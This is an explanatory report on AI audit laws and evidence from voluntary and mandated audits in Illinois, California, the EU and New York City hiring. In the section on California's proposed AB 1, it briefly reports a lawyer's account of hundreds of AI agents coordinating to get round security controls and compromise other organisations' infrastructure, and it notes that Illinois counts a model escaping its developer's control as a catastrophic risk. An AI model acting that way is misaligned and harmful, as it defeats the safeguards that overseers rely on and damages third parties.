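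No company has to hire one of these organisations. SB 813 expressly does not make an audit a condition of developing, deploying or operating AI in the state, although Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, refers to "California's new audit requirements". In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive, so a developer can use it in its defence but an injured person can still win.

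The companion law is stricter about who may work as an auditor. According to the text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". They must follow independence rules, keep their evidence for ten years and give the client a report that states what they did not assess and what they could not see. Anyone can report misconduct to the agency. An auditor who breaks the rules can be removed from the registry, after notice and a chance to put things right, and referred to the attorney general. The law does not set a fine of its own.

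Registration does not guarantee that an auditor is competent. Auditors must list any relevant certifications, describe their services in up to 500 words and submit their operating procedure, but the law does not tell the agency to assess whether the auditors are any good. The registry must state that registration is not an endorsement. Licensed accountants can meet most of the independence and reporting rules by following their profession's standards, and their own board investigates complaints against them. This spares them a second set of rules, but meeting those standards may not show that an accountant understands a language model.

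AB 1405 defines a "covered AI audit" as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor whom a developer voluntarily hires to check whether it obeys California's transparency law will therefore have to register. The bill does not apply if the developer hires the same person to check its product against moral principles that go beyond the law, so an auditor removed from the registry for dishonesty could apparently still sell ethical audits.

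SB 813 is broader, since its definition of a verification organisation refers to expertise in assessing "the risks posed by an AI system" and does not limit this to legal compliance or catastrophes. Depending on the criteria the agency writes, approved organisations could specialise in bias or in harm to children. This resembles part of what Brundage and colleagues want, because a public body would recognise good auditors and could withdraw that recognition. But auditors can work without it, and the agency has no duty to inspect their audits.

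Virginia has taken the smallest step. The Transparency Coalition reports that HB 797 directs a legislative commission on technology and science to study how the state could license independent AI auditors and to recommend legislation. The group expects lawmakers to consider a licensing bill in early 2027. Until one passes, auditors and developers have no new duties.

| | Who has to act | Starting date or deadline | What happens if they don't | Does it compel an audit? |
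|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois SB 315** | Large frontier developers | Yearly audits from 1 January 2028 | Civil penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | Yes |
| **California SB 813** | A state agency, and auditors who want its approval | Criteria and procedures due by 1 January 2028 | An auditor can lose its approval | No |
| **California AB 1405** | Anyone who sells audits of compliance with state law | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general | No |
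| **Virginia HB 797** | A legislative commission | Recommendations expected in time for a bill in early 2027 | No penalty for companies or auditors | No |

Illinois punishes developers but not auditors, so an auditor that approves a bad framework risks only its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit under another law. California can discipline auditors but cannot make developers hire them. None of the three states has adopted both approaches, which together would come close to the full position of requiring audits and supervising auditors.

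### Bills that would go further

California lawmakers returned to the subject on 7 December 2026 with AB 1, a bill from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that is still a proposal. Her page on the bill, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), explains that the state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers. The developers would also have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them.

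Unlike the Illinois law, it defines large developers as companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. It could therefore cover a start-up with huge investment and few customers that the Illinois law does not. Spending is probably a better test for catastrophic risk, since a model can be dangerous before it earns any money.

Bauer-Kahan's main argument is that the public learns too little about AI safety incidents. California's 2025 transparency law requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but she considers it unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met the threshold. One of them was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) said that hundreds of AI agents had coordinated, got round security controls and compromised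 other organisations' infrastructure. Much of what people know about such incidents comes from the companies' voluntary reports. An evaluator already working on site does not have to wait for the company to decide that an event is worth reporting.

Newsweek reports that the bill would also let a state emergency office order a developer to suspend the training, use or release of a model. The recommendations of the auditors discussed earlier were often ignored, but a regulator with this power could act on the findings itself. A second bill, SB 27, would make developers publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among safety work, research and customers, and have the figures independently verified. This audit is more modest and may be easier, because the auditor checks a quantity instead of judging whether a risk is acceptable.

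A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress would override for three years any state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody had formally introduced it when California's new session began. If Congress passed it as written, it could put the Illinois audits in doubt, depending on how courts understood "development". The Illinois Act does let developers comply by following a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent, but only if that standard also requires independent audits.

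### In the European Union, many companies assess themselves

Under the EU's AI Act, a duty can be binding without anyone outside the company checking compliance beforehand. High-risk systems need a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. Under Article 43, the kind of system determines who carries out the assessment.

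Some high-risk AI is part of a product that other EU safety laws already cover, such as a medical device or a lift. This AI counts as high-risk only if the product itself needs an outside assessment, and the same procedure then covers the AI. The assessor is usually a "notified body", a specialist organisation, often private, that a national authority has approved and continues to monitor. Its engineers carry out the assessment. This is the most developed form of the third position.

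The Act also lists sensitive uses of AI, and providers assess their own systems for most of them, including hiring, education, credit scoring, welfare decisions and much police work. A provider is the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. It checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are the exception. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied official European standards, and otherwise they need a notified body.

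| | Who does the check | Is the check compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| **High-risk AI in regulated products**, such as medical devices | Usually a notified body | Yes |
| **Biometric systems**, such as facial recognition | A notified body, or the provider if it has fully applied official standards | Yes |
| **Other listed high-risk uses**, such as hiring and welfare | The provider | Yes |
| **Codes of conduct under Article 95** | Whoever the company or the code chooses | No |
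| **Very large online platforms and search engines** | An independent auditor, every year | Yes |

This arrangement leaves much to the provider, as the fraud detector from the earlier example shows. If the software also decides who is eligible for benefits, it is a high-risk system, and its provider must document its accuracy and train it on suitable data. The provider itself then assesses whether it has met these requirements. It may also conclude that a system on the list is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, provided that it documents its reasons and the system does not profile people.

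Self-assessment under the Act still differs from a self-directed ethical audit because the law sets the baseline, a false declaration has legal consequences, and an authority can demand the documents afterwards. A provider that breaks its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the authority needs a reason to investigate, and until it has one, the company's own assessment is the only one. The argument that binding law is better than voluntary audits because somebody independent checks compliance therefore applies to only part of the AI Act.

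These duties will also start later than planned. The Act of 2024 scheduled most of the high-risk rules for August 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the rules for the listed uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. A company that sells hiring software in Europe therefore has another year in which a fairness audit is voluntary under the AI Act, although discrimination and data protection law already apply.

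Beyond these duties, Article 95 requires the authorities to encourage voluntary codes of conduct, which can extend some of the high-risk requirements to other systems or address wider concerns such as environmental impact, accessibility and the inclusion of different groups in design. The codes should have clear objectives and indicators to measure progress. This improves on the 2021 proposal, which Mökander and colleagues criticised for leaving open whether anyone would check the codes. But the final article still does not require an outside auditor, so a company can adopt a code, pick the indicators and report its own results.

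The yearly audits under the Digital Services Act are stricter. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for these audits. The auditor must give a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative one. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the auditor also recommends changes. The platform then has one month to adopt them or to explain in a report why it will not and what it will do instead. It must later publish both the audit report and its own report. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking its duties, far more than Illinois can impose on any large developer.

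This "comply or explain" rule falls between advice and a binding order, because the company can refuse but cannot keep its refusal secret. Article 37 also requires the auditor to check any commitments that the platform has made under the Act's codes of conduct. Joining a code may be voluntary, but once a platform has joined, the compulsory audit covers its commitments. Defenders of ethical auditing have long wanted something similar for ethical codes in AI, but the AI Act does not provide it.

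### Too few qualified auditors

The EU AI Act leaves most high-risk systems to self-assessment, at least for an initial period, but not because lawmakers trusted providers more than notified bodies, the outside certifiers. According to the Act's preamble, existing certifiers have experience of product safety, while the risks from AI in areas like hiring are different. The Commission may later extend outside assessment to the other listed uses, but it must consider whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

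Auditors are in short supply, although nobody seems to have measured the shortage well. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Brundage and colleagues say that one of the most urgent challenges is to expand auditing firms quickly without lowering quality. The European think tank interface wants the EU and its member states to fund new capacity through grants and competitions, and to consider expanding government testing. It cites a forecast that AI assurance will be worth $276 billion a year worldwide by 2030, but growing demand does not guarantee enough auditors.

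The number of specialists an audit law requires depends heavily on its scope, as a rough calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose a state has ten large frontier developers, and each needs a yearly audit that takes eight specialists three months. That is 240 specialist-months a year, or 20 full-time people. If the law also covered 2,000 hiring, credit and welfare systems, and each needed four specialists for three months a year, it would take another 2,000 full-time people. If only 500 qualified specialists existed, the audits would have to become much quicker, or unqualified people would do them.

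Supporters of compulsory audits can answer that a profession often appears only after the law creates demand for it, as happened with British accountants after 1844. The precedent is encouraging but not very close, because accountants were checking sums of money, which people already knew how to count. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it is still very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know. It is also hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system, and there is little agreement on which risks matter most. More auditors would not solve these problems unless some of them also did research.

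This argument concerns timing more than principle. Illinois allowed about a year and a half between the governor's signature and the first audits, and its audit requirement applies to few companies. A law that required audits of thousands of employers from the same date would probably produce many reports but little real scrutiny.

### What audits for catastrophic risk leave out

In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. The warnings imply that a good law would have to avoid all three failures, and the Illinois Act does worst at addressing everyday harm.

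Its audits concern catastrophic risk, which the Act defines narrowly. A single incident has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

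Almost none of the harms in the earlier examples come close to meeting this definition. An auditor would have no duty to mention a hiring tool that wrongly rejected thousands of women, a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice to people in a hundred separate conversations, or an agent that left some groups with fewer written records than others. Such harms may be large in total, but no single incident is large enough, and none involves a model helping with a weapon, attacking anyone or escaping.

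Legislators can reasonably defend the Act's narrow focus on catastrophe. A catastrophe might be irreversible, and few people are qualified to look for the warning signs. Discrimination law already lets rejected applicants bring claims, whereas people killed by a novel weapon could not bring one. The Act also leaves duties under other laws untouched. But compulsory audits need not be this narrow. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors look at errors that harm individual users, and at social effects such as addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to assess risks that include discrimination, damage to elections and harm to people's mental health.

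A narrow audit can also give a false impression of a company's other conduct. A developer that passes in Illinois may truthfully advertise that independent experts have audited its safety practices, and an employer who buys its model to sort job applications may assume somebody checked it for bias. The Illinois Act forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework, but not about fairness. HireVue caused similar confusion when it presented an audit of one use of its product as an audit of the whole product.

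Voluntary ethical audits could fill some of this gap, but they have the least supervision here. California could supervise them without making audits mandatory if it extended its registry to everyone who sells audits of AI systems against published principles. These auditors would then have to state in their reports the scope of the audit and what they could not see, which many ethical audits have failed to make clear. Small specialist firms and university groups would face more fees and paperwork, and some might stop auditing when there are already too few auditors.

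## What voluntary audits have found and changed

Compulsory audits in Illinois do not begin until 2028, but companies have volunteered for ethical audits since at least 2018. A company may not fix the problems an auditor finds, and the fixes it does make may not help anyone. Published audits provide fairly good evidence about whether auditors find problems, some evidence about whether companies fix them, and almost none about whether the fixes reduce harm.

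### A year inside AstraZeneca

*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) gives the most detailed account of a voluntary ethical audit. Mökander and Floridi followed the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent an audit. They joined weekly meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people for one to two hours each, some more than once.

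AstraZeneca's board published principles in November 2020 stating that the company's use of data and AI should be private and secure; explainable and transparent; fair; accountable; and human-centric and socially beneficial. A compliance document then broke each principle into more specific commitments, such as an effort to use "robust, inclusive datasets" under fairness. The company also wrote an online playbook for staff, set up a board to review high-risk uses and started an internal advice service. Its business areas, which operate independently, could design their own procedures as long as these fitted the principles.

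In the last quarter of 2021, AstraZeneca brought in a professional services firm, which Mökander and Floridi agreed not to name. The auditors reviewed governance across the company and then examined selected AI projects in more depth. This process audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, roughly a year's work for one person, although the researchers call it relatively light-touch. About four full-time staff had also worked on AI governance during 2020 and 2021. A start-up with ten employees might not be able to afford this as easily as a company with 76,000.

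The auditors asked open questions rather than using a yes-or-no checklist, and this worked well. They asked staff how and why they had built a system and what evidence would show that it was fair. According to Mökander and Floridi, the most fruitful moments came when the company's experts and the auditors discussed different ways of measuring a model's properties.

The audit also had an effect before it began. Managers talked to their teams about the principles, and business areas developed procedures to demonstrate compliance. One interviewee worried that staff were concentrating on the audit and forgetting its purpose. Even so, these changes are good evidence that a voluntary audit can push a large organisation to act on principles it might otherwise only have published.

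The scope caused more trouble, because people in the company disagreed about what counted as AI. Internal auditors feared that a narrow definition would hide risks, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would add bureaucracy to well-established methods. AstraZeneca settled on a list of examples, which excluded a standard statistical test during data analysis but included an automated test that assigned patients to different arms of a clinical trial. The list was practical, but it made the company's AI systems difficult to inventory. The auditors therefore depended on the business to identify projects to examine, and could say little about any others.

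They also had trouble with systems AstraZeneca had bought from suppliers. Neither the company nor the auditors could fully see what data the suppliers had used to train these systems. When the auditors asked about one system, an employee replied, "We don't have access to that data", and told them to ask the external partner. Mökander and Floridi conclude that a company must apply the same requirements to all the AI it uses, since otherwise it may outsource its most sensitive projects.

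The auditors did not test any code, datasets or model outputs. One interviewee complained that the audit covered only basic assumptions and the completeness of documents, adding, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" Mökander and Floridi reply that process audits require less access to trade secrets and can improve future systems as well as existing ones. They concede, however, that a process audit cannot verify how a self-learning system affects people over time.

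AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate through a studentship that his university administered. He and Floridi disclose this and say that their research was independent, but they acknowledge that such funding can pressure researchers to report positive results. A bigger limitation is that they set out to describe the difficulties of auditing and did not measure its effect on AI systems. They give no example of a model that AstraZeneca corrected or withdrew because of the audit, so the case shows that the company changed how it governed AI, but not that its AI affected patients differently.

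### Three published audits

HireVue, pymetrics and Facebook each let outsiders publish an account of their audits. The table draws on ORCAA's report, on *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) and on *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* (Murphy and Cacace, 2020).

| | HireVue | pymetrics | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Is one use of the hiring assessments fair to different groups? | Does the screening software apply the fairness test that the company says it applies? | How do the main app's policies and products affect civil rights in the US? |
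| **Access** | Documents, staff and outside stakeholders | Source code, internal manuals and the data from one client project | Staff, executives and policies, but not the full details of AI fairness programmes |
| **Finding** | The assessments work as advertised, with several concerns to address | The software passes | Real progress, but also serious setbacks |
| **What the company did next** | Reported some repairs and publicised the favourable conclusion | Planned to give the report to clients, and wrote a paper with the auditors | Expanded some rules and created a senior civil rights post, but left disputed posts up |

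### Pymetrics: deep access, narrow question

Pymetrics asks a client's best employees to play a set of games, trains a model on the results and uses it to find job applicants who play similarly. The company said every model it released met the four-fifths rule, an American guideline under which every group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. In the summer of 2020, researchers from Northeastern University checked this claim.

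The researchers tested whether a dishonest client could trick the software, for instance by supplying data from only one demographic group or having one employee play the games 50 times while pretending to be 50 people. They fed the software manipulated data but could not get a biased model past its checks, because every route through the code led to the fairness test. They also found that the software's method of filling in missing game results affected some groups more than others. When they repeated the fairness test with other methods, the model still passed at the thresholds that pymetrics normally used.

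Human error was a greater risk, because nothing in the software prevented an employee from skipping the fairness test and releasing a biased model. Pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second employee. The auditors thought these checks gave a reasonable level of assurance. Few outsiders could have found the weakness without seeing the code and the company's procedures.

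Wilson and colleagues had agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or to examine combinations of race and gender, so their audit could miss a disparity affecting black women in particular. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups play the games, and 50 white men, 60 white women, 60 black men and 40 black women pass. Women pass at 91% of the men's rate and black applicants at 91% of the white applicants' rate, so the model meets the rule for both gender and race. But black women pass at only 67% of the rate for white women or black men.

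Pymetrics was interested in testing for gaps between combinations of race and gender, but American regulators did not recognise these combinations as protected groups. A company that chose a less accurate model to meet a standard outside the regulations might have faced a legal challenge. The law therefore discouraged voluntary audits from going beyond it, which counts against the idea that ethics simply starts where compliance ends. A later audit by BABL AI did cover these combinations, according to a summary from Harver, which now offers the pymetrics assessments. The summary mentions "bias audit requirements", which suggests that new rules helped widen the audit's scope.

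Like ORCAA at HireVue, the auditors also did not examine whether the games predict how well people do their jobs.

The audit was unusually open. The university published the contract and budget, and the auditors could report unfavourable results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem. But at the company's request, they redacted a section of *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues) that describes how pymetrics trains its models, and referred readers to a less detailed version in the joint paper. Four of the joint paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, but the paper states that those four did not write or alter the audit's methods or results.

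Neither document lists anything that pymetrics fixed because of the audit. The scope was so narrow that there may have been little to fix. The result is useful to an employer who wants to know whether the company's claim is true, but it is not an example of an audit that changed a company's conduct.

### HireVue: what changed because of the audit

ORCAA had less technical access at HireVue than the auditors had at pymetrics. HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) contrasts the code review at pymetrics with ORCAA's audit, which relied on documents, interviews and trying the platform as a candidate would. But ORCAA asked a broader question and heard concerns that a code review would probably have missed, such as whether candidates understood what they were being assessed on.

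ORCAA's report lists 20 steps in response to these concerns and gives the status of each in December 2020, about seven months after the audit:

| Status | Steps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Finished or begun before the audit** | 6 | Testing scores for group differences; removing visual analysis |
| **Completed since the audit** | 4 | Scoring short answers by algorithm; making scores less sensitive to the choice between synonyms |
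| **In progress** | 5 | Studying whether accents affect scores |
| **Planned** | 5 | Surveying job-seekers who might avoid the assessment |

Only four of the 20 steps were therefore both new and complete, and that count comes from HireVue itself. The change to how HireVue handled short answers is the clearest link between the audit and a fix, though nobody has shown that the change helped the candidates concerned.

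HireVue's best-known change was to stop using candidates' facial movements to help score their interviews. ORCAA's report confirms that this phase-out began before the audit, so it had other causes. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) reports that the company dropped facial analysis partly because of criticism such as a 2019 complaint to the Federal Trade Commission by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group. According to a critique republished by Low (2021), an adviser on AI fairness also resigned in 2019 over the company's reluctance to drop it. In *Industry leadership*, HireVue instead cited its own research showing that visual analysis had a much weaker connection with job performance than other parts of the assessment. These explanations may all be partly right.

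HireVue announced the end of facial analysis and the audit's favourable conclusion at about the same time, which made it easy to credit the audit with ending facial analysis. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021) used the case to ask whether such audits make algorithms less biased or are "simply good PR". ORCAA's list suggests that the HireVue audit led to some fixes, though fewer and smaller than the publicity implied.

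### Facebook: better rules, disputed decisions

Facebook's audit was much larger. It ran for two years, and the auditors consulted more than 100 civil rights organisations. Facebook assigned three staff to support the auditors full-time and at least 15 others part-time. The company initially made no commitment to publish anything, and changed its position only after pressure from campaigners.

Murphy and Cacace say their urging led Facebook to adopt a much broader policy against voter suppression, which now also covered, for instance, threats that voters would get into trouble with the police. Facebook also wrote rules against interference in the 2020 census and agreed to hire a vice president for civil rights. These are substantial changes, and the audit probably deserves part of the credit.

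However, a better rule protects people only if the company applies it. Facebook left up Trump posts in May 2020, including two about postal voting that the auditors thought clearly violated its policies. The auditors had persuaded the company to fill a gap in its rules, but they could not control how managers interpreted the new rule when a powerful politician was involved.

The first achievement on the auditors' list came from litigation. In March 2019, Facebook settled several discrimination lawsuits and agreed that advertisers in the US could no longer target housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or postcode. The plaintiffs also gained the right to test whether the reforms worked. Facebook then promised more than the settlement required, including a public library of job and credit ads. The audit may have helped secure these additional commitments, but the central reform was a legal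 obligation under the settlement. Similarly, Facebook's new privacy reviews came from a $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission.

Even the reform of advertising may not have ended the harm. In December 2019, researchers from Northeastern University and the non-profit Upturn studied the new system and suggested that its algorithms could still produce biased audiences, even after Facebook had removed information about protected groups. The auditors relied on this outside research for evidence about whether women and men now see the same job ads, which is much harder to verify than the removal of a targeting option.

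Facebook had also begun to test its AI models for bias. For instance, its camera for video calls tracked people of some genders and skin tones less well, so engineers built more varied test data to improve it. But teams could choose whether to use the company's fairness tools, and the auditors could not judge how well these tools worked, partly because they lacked full details. The auditors recommended mandatory checks for every team. Facebook agreed to add civil rights questions to some product reviews, but all but one of these reviews were voluntary.

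### Promises to the White House

The companies in the four cases agreed to outside scrutiny, so they may behave better than others. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger group. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments on matters such as testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. The White House created no audit or other mechanism to check compliance.

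Wang and colleagues turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on about 76% of the scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed last, scored lowest, at 13%.

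The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief would need in order to copy it. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was about 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but this cannot be right if 11 companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7%.)

These scores measure what outsiders can verify, which may differ from what the companies did. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. High scores can also mislead. The average for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models received full marks. Meta earned a point for working with child protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child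 sexual exploitation.

The researchers also did not measure what the companies would have done without the commitments, so the study cannot show that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. For example, every company reported what its models could do, but they might have done so anyway because it helps to sell the models. The study is still a good argument for audits, because an auditor with confidential access could distinguish a company that keeps its security measures private from one that has none.

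### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

The effects of voluntary schemes are easier to study in an industry where regulators have measured the harm for years. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes how the American chemical industry's trade association started the Responsible Care programme in 1989 in response to the industry's poor public image. Members promised to follow codes on safety and pollution prevention and sent the association confidential assessments of their own performance.

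King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether membership led to cleaner production. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that they sampled 1,500 chemical companies and allowed for differences in plant size and products (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Members had reduced their pollution, but significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from a scheme's reputation without doing the work.

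Slower progress among members does not prove that membership caused it, since companies with harder pollution problems may have been keener to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to account for this by using factors that influence a company's decision to join but should not directly affect pollution at a given plant. Their data covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list this study with King and Lenox's as evidence that voluntary pollution programmes can be counterproductive, but they also cite research that found such programmes quite effective.

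Responsible Care did better on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), the same two economists compared 2,963 plants over the same years and found that participation in the program reduced accidents. A plausible explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its workers, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If so, voluntary schemes for AI should do better at preventing failures that also hurt the developer, such as the theft of a valuable model, than at protecting job applicants who never learn why the software rejected them.

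Responsible Care is an imperfect guide to voluntary audits, because its members assessed themselves in the years these studies cover. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, the programme did not require all participants to get independent certification until 2005. The poor results on pollution are therefore evidence against promises that nobody outside the industry checks, but much weaker evidence about what a thorough outside audit could have achieved.

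## What a legally required audit achieved in New York hiring

Since July 2023, employers in New York City have had to hire outside auditors to check some hiring software and publish the results. When audits are voluntary, companies can skip them, do them themselves or keep the results secret, so the city's experience is a test of whether a legal requirement fixes these problems. Researchers have still found few published audits, and most of those have gaps in their data.

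### What the law requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website before using the tool. It must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces these duties.

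The law covers jobs based at least part-time in a New York office, and remote jobs attached to one. It places duties on the employer but not on the company that built the software. A tool counts only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer that gives the software's score the same weight as an interview therefore falls outside the law, even though another employer using the same software may need an audit.

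The auditor must compare candidates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The voluntary audit of pymetrics left out these combinations. The published summary must give the number of candidates in each category, their selection rates and the resulting ratios. It must also explain where the data came from and state how many people of unknown sex or race the tool assessed. The auditor may leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data.

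A first violation costs up to $500, and each later one costs $500 to $1,500. Each day an employer uses an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation, so using one for a year could cost roughly $182,000 to $546,500. Failing to notify candidates is a further violation.

No audit result counts as a failure under Local Law 144. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an official set of questions and answers, confirms that the law requires no specific action whatever the audit's results. The final rule includes a sample audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which Asian women score above the median only a third as often as Hispanic men. An employer with these figures would satisfy the law by publishing them.

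The same employer might still be breaking discrimination law, which other authorities enforce. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* connects the audits with an amendment to the state's human rights law. An employer whose practice has unequal effects may have to show that the practice meets a business need that no less discriminatory one could meet. An audit that shows unequal effects can therefore have legal consequences, but only if somebody uses it to bring a case.

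Candidates gain little control. The notice must let a candidate request an alternative selection process, but the final rule explicitly does not require the employer to provide one. Some lawyers and researchers still describe this as a right to opt out of the software.

### The impact ratio and the people it leaves out

A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. This just meets the four-fifths rule that pymetrics used. Regulators generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact, though it does not prove discrimination.

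Now suppose that the tool also rejected 20 applicants who did not state their sex. The city's rules keep them out of the calculation, so the audit still reports 0.8 and merely notes that there were 20 unknowns. The true ratio depends on who they were:

| Who the 20 rejected applicants were | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All women** | 50 of 100 (50%) | 40 of 120 (33.3%) | 0.67 |
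| **Ten women and ten men** | 50 of 110 (45.5%) | 40 of 110 (36.4%) | 0.80 |
| **All men** | 50 of 120 (41.7%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.96 |

Gerchick and colleagues use a more general version of this calculation, for cases where the audit does not reveal whether the unknown applicants advanced. They assume that all of them belong to one group and hold the other groups' rates constant. The group's true selection rate must then lie between these limits:

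lowest rate = selected ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

highest rate = (selected + unknown applicants) ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

For the women in the example, the limits are 40 ÷ 120 and 60 ÷ 120. Dividing each by the men's rate of 50% gives an impact ratio from 0.67 to 1. A published figure of 0.8 is therefore compatible with both a large disparity and equality, even though only 20 of the 220 applicants are unknown.

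The metric has another weakness when a tool produces scores instead of decisions. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, which gives a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and they are 16 men and four women, women advance at a quarter of the men's rate, but the audit would still show no difference. Employers choose their own cut-offs, so an audit based on the median may be a poor guide to whom a particular employer interviews.

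### Why the number of missing audits is unknown

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, recruited 155 Cornell University students to look for audits as a job-seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit report. The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates. It also drew on a list that included employers already known to have published audits, so the share among all New York employers could be lower.

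The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such software, or might use it in a way that falls outside the definition. It might also have ignored the law, commissioned an audit and withheld it, or posted the report where nobody could find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law. When they wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs.

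The definition makes such answers hard to check. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, an account by one of the study's partners, gives the example of a company that uses AI to analyse a candidate's voice and body language. If the company says that a couple of other factors matter equally, it needs no audit. A hiring manager might in practice look mainly at the AI's score, but it is not clear how an outsider would find out. Conversely, one employer published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law did not cover its tool, so even the small number of published audits includes at least one that the employer considered voluntary.

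The city chose the narrow definition deliberately. Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, analysed 46 public comments on the draft rules and interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, including many auditors, between July and December 2023. Civil society groups had often asked the city to drop the words "substantially assist", because employers could use them to declare themselves exempt. The city kept the words, as industry groups wanted. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted said that software vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken it.

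Fear of lawsuits gives employers another reason not to publish their audits. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. An employer that publishes a low ratio gives evidence to regulators and rejected applicants, whereas one that publishes nothing risks a fine but may never receive one. The earlier model predicted the same self-selection for voluntary audits, except that here employers drop out after seeing the result.

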